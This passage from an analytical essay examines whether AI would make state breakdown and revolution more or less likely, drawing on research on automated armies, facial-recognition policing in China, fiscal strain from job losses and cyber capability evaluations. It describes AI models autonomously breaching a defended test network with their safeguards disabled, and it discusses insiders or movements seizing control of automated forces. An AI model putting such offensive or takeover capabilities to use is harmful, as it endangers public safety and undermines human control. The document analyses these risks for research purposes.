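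To stop a few insiders from monopolizing AI, they propose that developers make general reasoning and strategy capabilities public wherever possible, while keeping tighter control over weapons research and hacking. Wider access makes it harder for a president or chief executive to outmanoeuvre everyone else, but it also gives outside movements capable advice and as much clerical help as they need. The trade-off may still be worthwhile, because a head of state can put AI to far more dangerous uses than a movement with no army can.

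A downloadable model is also available to a movement's rivals. If every contender in a collapse uses the same model for advice and clerical work, none of them gains much on the others, and a party with more members and guns keeps most of its advantage. The bigger effect may be to let more groups compete. Groups that were once too small to print a newspaper or keep a membership list could now do both, so the next collapse might attract eight contenders instead of five.

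## Would AI make state breakdown more or less common?

In the imaginary country of the last section, raising the yearly chance of breakdown from 1% to 2% would help a radical movement about as much as doubling its chance of winning after a breakdown. It would also help every other movement in the country, including those that don't use AI. AI's effect on how often armies stop obeying could therefore matter more than anything it does for a particular party. There are serious arguments both that AI will make breakdowns rarer and that it will make them more common.

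### An army that cannot go home

Petrograd's garrison ignored its orders, conscripts in Tehran shot their officers, and Afghan soldiers accepted money for the journey home. Machines have no relatives among the protesters and gain nothing from an amnesty, so an army of them would do none of these things unless someone else took control of it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and that people could lose this influence as AI takes over the work. Soldiers and police restrain a ruler in two ways. If he antagonizes them, or does too much harm to the people they come from, they can overthrow him or stand aside while somebody else does. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as a whole organization. AI could weaken both restraints, because the ruler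 would need fewer people and could more safely offend those he no longer needed.

Automating an army would probably remove disobedience among soldiers before disobedience among commanders, since somebody would still have to command the machines. It would have helped the tsar more against the Petrograd recruits who mutinied than against the generals who told him to abdicate.

A government might need to automate only a small part of its army to stay in power. A few disciplined units might have saved Kerensky, and special forces were enough to put down the unrest in Qazvin in 1994. A few thousand reliable machines near the capital might also be enough. They could help keep human soldiers loyal too, since most soldiers want to be on the winning side.

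Kulveit and colleagues expect rulers to want AI-based forces, because countries that keep relying on people for defence may fall behind their rivals. AI systems also don't take bribes or build their own power bases, if a ruler can control them.

An obedient army can still be defeated, as Lon Nol's was when its supplies ran out, even though most of its soldiers obeyed orders. Robots would also need ammunition, electricity and spare parts. An automated army, which is still only a forecast, would therefore make a takeover like those in Petrograd or Tehran much harder, but it would do less to stop a movement that could besiege cities.

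If armies could no longer check a government by defecting, whoever holds the state would be safer, including radicals who have just seized it. A movement that inherited a working automated army would have less need for commissars like those the Bolsheviks sent to watch their officers. State breakdown could become rarer, while radical governments could become harder to remove.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

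Surveillance acts earlier than an army, by stopping a crowd from forming, so soldiers never have to decide whether to shoot. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which studied facial recognition in China, is the most thorough test of whether AI helps with this.

They combined records of local unrest with records of government procurement. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database built from news reports, and sorted them into protests, demands and threats. They also picked out 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies from almost three million procurement contracts. One, with a city police department in Heilongjiang province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

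Police buy AI where there is trouble, so comparing places that had a lot of police AI with places that had little would have been misleading. Beraja and colleagues first showed that when unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely figures vary, the police there bought about 0.2 standard deviations more AI in the following quarter.

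To get around this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which the police cannot control. Some weather, such as thunder on days when people are protesting elsewhere in China, makes local unrest more or less likely. They tested whether the same weather that makes unrest more likely led to less unrest where the police had already accumulated more AI.

An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect of the weather by a quarter, or by about half when the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Cameras without the AI had no clear effect, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals, schools and public banks. This last result makes it less likely that the police AI was just a sign of a well-run local government.

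The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a rough 95% range from almost no effect to a cut of about half. The baseline result is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Versions of the analysis that account for population give slightly larger and firmer estimates.

Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks. This is a small step towards what Kulveit and colleagues describe, because it leaves fewer officers on the street who could refuse an order.

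None of this measures whether an army obeys. China's army was under firm control throughout the period, and most of the unrest was local. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think AI is the main source of China's political stability. Their data also predate today's language models. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) points out that these models do well at several tasks that are already part of state surveillance, such as classifying texts and analysing social networks. Russia's Oculus system, for instance, detects banned material online and helps the authorities monitor people who share it.

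Kuran's model of protest suggests how a modest effect on small protests could have a large effect on revolutions. If surveillance lets the police identify and arrest the one person willing to protest alone, the nine who would have followed never come out, and no cascade starts. The nine still dislike the government as much as before, so the government depends on the surveillance continuing to work.

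### When every machine stops together

If 1,000 soldiers each have a 10% chance of refusing an order and each decides alone, about 900 will obey, and the government will almost never lose half its force. If 1,000 robots run the same software, with a 10% chance of a fault that stops them all, the average number that obey is still 900, but one time in ten the government has no force at all.

Real soldiers influence each other's decisions, as the surrenders in Paktia showed, so the true difference is smaller. But a faulty software update could disable a whole force in minutes, while even a fast cascade of defections usually takes days, giving a government time to offer concessions or bring in other troops.

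Machines also depend on the people who supply and repair them, as Afghanistan's Black Hawks did, and most governments that want automated forces would have to buy them abroad. Governments can already buy surveillance systems this way. Beraja and colleagues found 176 export deals by Chinese facial-recognition companies, and winning a contract from police in a restive area made a company roughly three times as likely to start exporting. A government without its own engineers can buy systems it could not build, but the supplier can stop sending parts and updates. This gives the supplier's government much the same hold over the buyer as any other external sponsor would have.

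Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe the danger of a few insiders taking control of the machines. If a radical movement took control of them instead, it would gain an army that could fight for it the same day, whereas the Taliban in 2021 had to find their own men to use the weapons they captured.

Automation is therefore likely to make breakdown rarer but more sudden and complete. Governments would also get less warning, because desertions would not rise beforehand.

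### Lost jobs and unpaid soldiers

AI could also make the traditional causes of collapse more common. If it replaced large numbers of workers, a government would collect less tax on wages while more people needed its help. The government would borrow until lenders refused, then pay its soldiers and officials late. Many of their relatives would also be out of work, and the soldiers might eventually refuse an order to clear the streets.

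Goldstone's theory makes this more worrying, because AI could produce all three of his pressures at the same time, as population growth once did. The state would run short of money, graduates would compete for a shrinking number of good positions, and cities would fill with people who had lost their incomes.

Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect the first step. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complex ones. AI may be able to do the complex tasks too. If it did, workers would no longer receive most of the money now paid for labour, which has made up around 60% of the American economy for over a century.

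Kulveit and colleagues, however, expect the state to tax the profits that AI generates, which would make it resemble an oil-rich rentier state. It would have less reason to listen to its citizens but plenty of money to keep the army and the elite loyal, so on this view the same job losses would make the government more secure.

Which of these happens depends mostly on where the profits go. If AI halved total wages, a government that raises 60% of its revenue from wages would lose 30% of its revenue. Taxes on profits would make up the whole loss if the lost wages became profits of companies at home and the government taxed them at the same rate. If the profits went to a company abroad that it could not tax, it would have to borrow or cut spending by the amount it lost.

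Empty treasuries have weakened states before, as in France in 1789. The claim that AI would empty treasuries is a prediction, and Kulveit and colleagues do not test it against any government's accounts. Even a government short of money may not become weak, because it can pay its soldiers before anybody else.

### Messages to the barracks

If enough soldiers believed false, AI-written reports of surrenders, some would desert, and the reports would start to come true. The same tactic could work on officials, since a tax collector who expects a new government next week has little reason to annoy its supporters.

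AI could also be used to forge orders, by copying a commander's voice to tell a unit to withdraw. The unit would think it was obeying, but the government would have lost control of it. Even a few such forgeries might make officers delay genuine orders until they had checked them.

This could happen sooner than a fiscal collapse, because the technology already exists and the economy wouldn't have to change. But the evidence doesn't extend to soldiers, because the experiments with AI persuasion tested only civilians, who risked nothing.

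Governments can use the same tools. Software that sorts millions of messages for banned material could also pick out soldiers who talk about going home. Fake videos could also help a government, because soldiers who know that anyone can make them may stop believing real ones. The Taliban's films of men returning home unharmed worked because viewers trusted them. Without that trust, news of a real defection could spread more slowly.

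### Breaking into a network is not breaking a state

AI has improved very quickly at attacking computer systems. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while an older model never succeeded. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute had expected the network to withstand attacks for much longer.

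The conditions favoured the attackers. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results do not show what the public versions would do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

In other tests, AI agents moved industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory belonging to the consultancy Booz Allen, according to Townsend (2026) in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*. Attacks outside the laboratory have been less dramatic, though this is changing. In early November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, but experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of weaknesses being found (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented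 rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, though none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber chief* forecasts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

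Defenders also have AI, and software companies are fixing weaknesses at record rates. But Dave Chismon, a senior official at the agency, thinks attackers will gain more because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

A successful attack on a network gives the attacker control of some computers, but most soldiers, police and officials can carry out orders without them. Officers can use radios and messengers, and a government can pay its troops in cash for a while. Engineers start repairs at once. A power cut is also a smaller shock than the siege of Phnom Penh or the 2026 air raids on Iran, and most soldiers kept obeying orders through both.

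An attack would break an army only if it lasted long enough, or hit the right target, to change what soldiers do. Cutting off their pay for several months might be enough. Cutting off communications to isolated garrisons while a movement surrounded them might work faster, because the soldiers would not know whether help was coming. Both attacks would worsen problems the government already had. The institute's tests did not measure these effects on soldiers, and the simulation they ran in had no soldiers or garrisons.

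Automation would change this comparison, because the more of its army a government runs through a network, the more the effects of hacking that network would resemble those of a mutiny. A state that automated its forces to protect itself from its own soldiers would become more exposed to hackers and to the faults described earlier.

### Which states would change first

A weak government that relies on a sponsor, like Kabul's before 2021, would feel these effects in a different order than a rich government with large security forces, like China's, would.

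| Effect of AI | Weak state with a sponsor | Rich state with large security forces |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and automated forces | Later, and mostly bought abroad | First, because it can pay for machines and engineers |
| Sudden failure of those systems | First, because a supplier can cut it off | Later, and mainly through insiders or hackers |
| Lost jobs and tax revenue | Mostly indirect, through a sponsor's budget or money sent home by workers abroad | First to lose jobs, but better able to borrow and to tax AI profits |
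| Messages to soldiers | First, because many are badly paid and doubt that help will come | Only in a serious crisis |
| Attacks on infrastructure | Fewer systems to attack, slower repairs | More systems to attack, faster repairs |

AI would probably widen the gap in stability between rich authoritarian states and weak ones. Rich authoritarian states were already hard to overthrow, and they will get the protective technology first. Weak states will get it late and depend on others to keep it running, and their soldiers are the easiest to frighten or mislead. Breakdown is already most likely in weak states, and radical movements mostly win there, so the risk of them seizing power in these states could rise even if breakdown became less common worldwide.

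The states most exposed to lost revenue may lie between these extremes, with more wages to lose than Mali and less ability to borrow than China. A middle-income country that earns much of its income from office work for foreign customers could lose those jobs to AI and be unable to tax the foreign company that supplies it.

AI could let a foreign sponsor protect a weak government with drones and robots at little risk to the sponsor's own people, and the sponsor might then stay for much longer. American voters tired of the war in Afghanistan partly because Americans were dying there. AI could therefore make breakdowns rarer in the states where they are now most common, for as long as the sponsor remained interested. When the sponsor did leave, the government would have even less of an army of its own than Ghani's government had.

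### How anyone would know

It could take several decades of counting collapses to be confident that the rate had changed. The Political Instability Task Force's narrow count gives at most four or five long collapses per decade. If AI doubled that rate, we would expect about nine in the next decade. But even with an unchanged rate, roughly one decade in 25 would have nine or more by chance, and a doubled rate would often produce fewer than nine.

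Measurements taken inside armies would reveal more, and sooner:

- **Desertions and refused orders**, per thousand soldiers per month. A rise in many countries at once would suggest that AI was making breakdown more likely.
- **Late pay** for soldiers and police, together with the share of government revenue that comes from wages. These would show whether job losses were reaching the army.
- **How many people a government needs** to put down a protest of a given size. If that number fell steadily, defection would be losing its force as a check.
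- **How long automated systems keep working** without foreign parts, technicians or software updates. An inspector could test this before a crisis.
- **How long orders and pay stop** after a cyberattack. The number of attacks says little about whether a government can still function.

Governments keep most of these figures secret, and weak ones may not know them, as with Cambodia's phantom soldiers. Researchers could still use Beraja and colleagues' method. If an army introduced message monitoring or automated guards in some districts before others, researchers could check whether the same shock, such as a missed payday or a lost battle, led to fewer desertions in the districts that had the technology.

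A fall in the number of protests would be the easiest change to see, but it could easily be misread. People might have become more content, or the police might have become better at finding those who would have started a protest before they acted. In the second case, the government would look stable by every ordinary measure until the system for finding those people failed.
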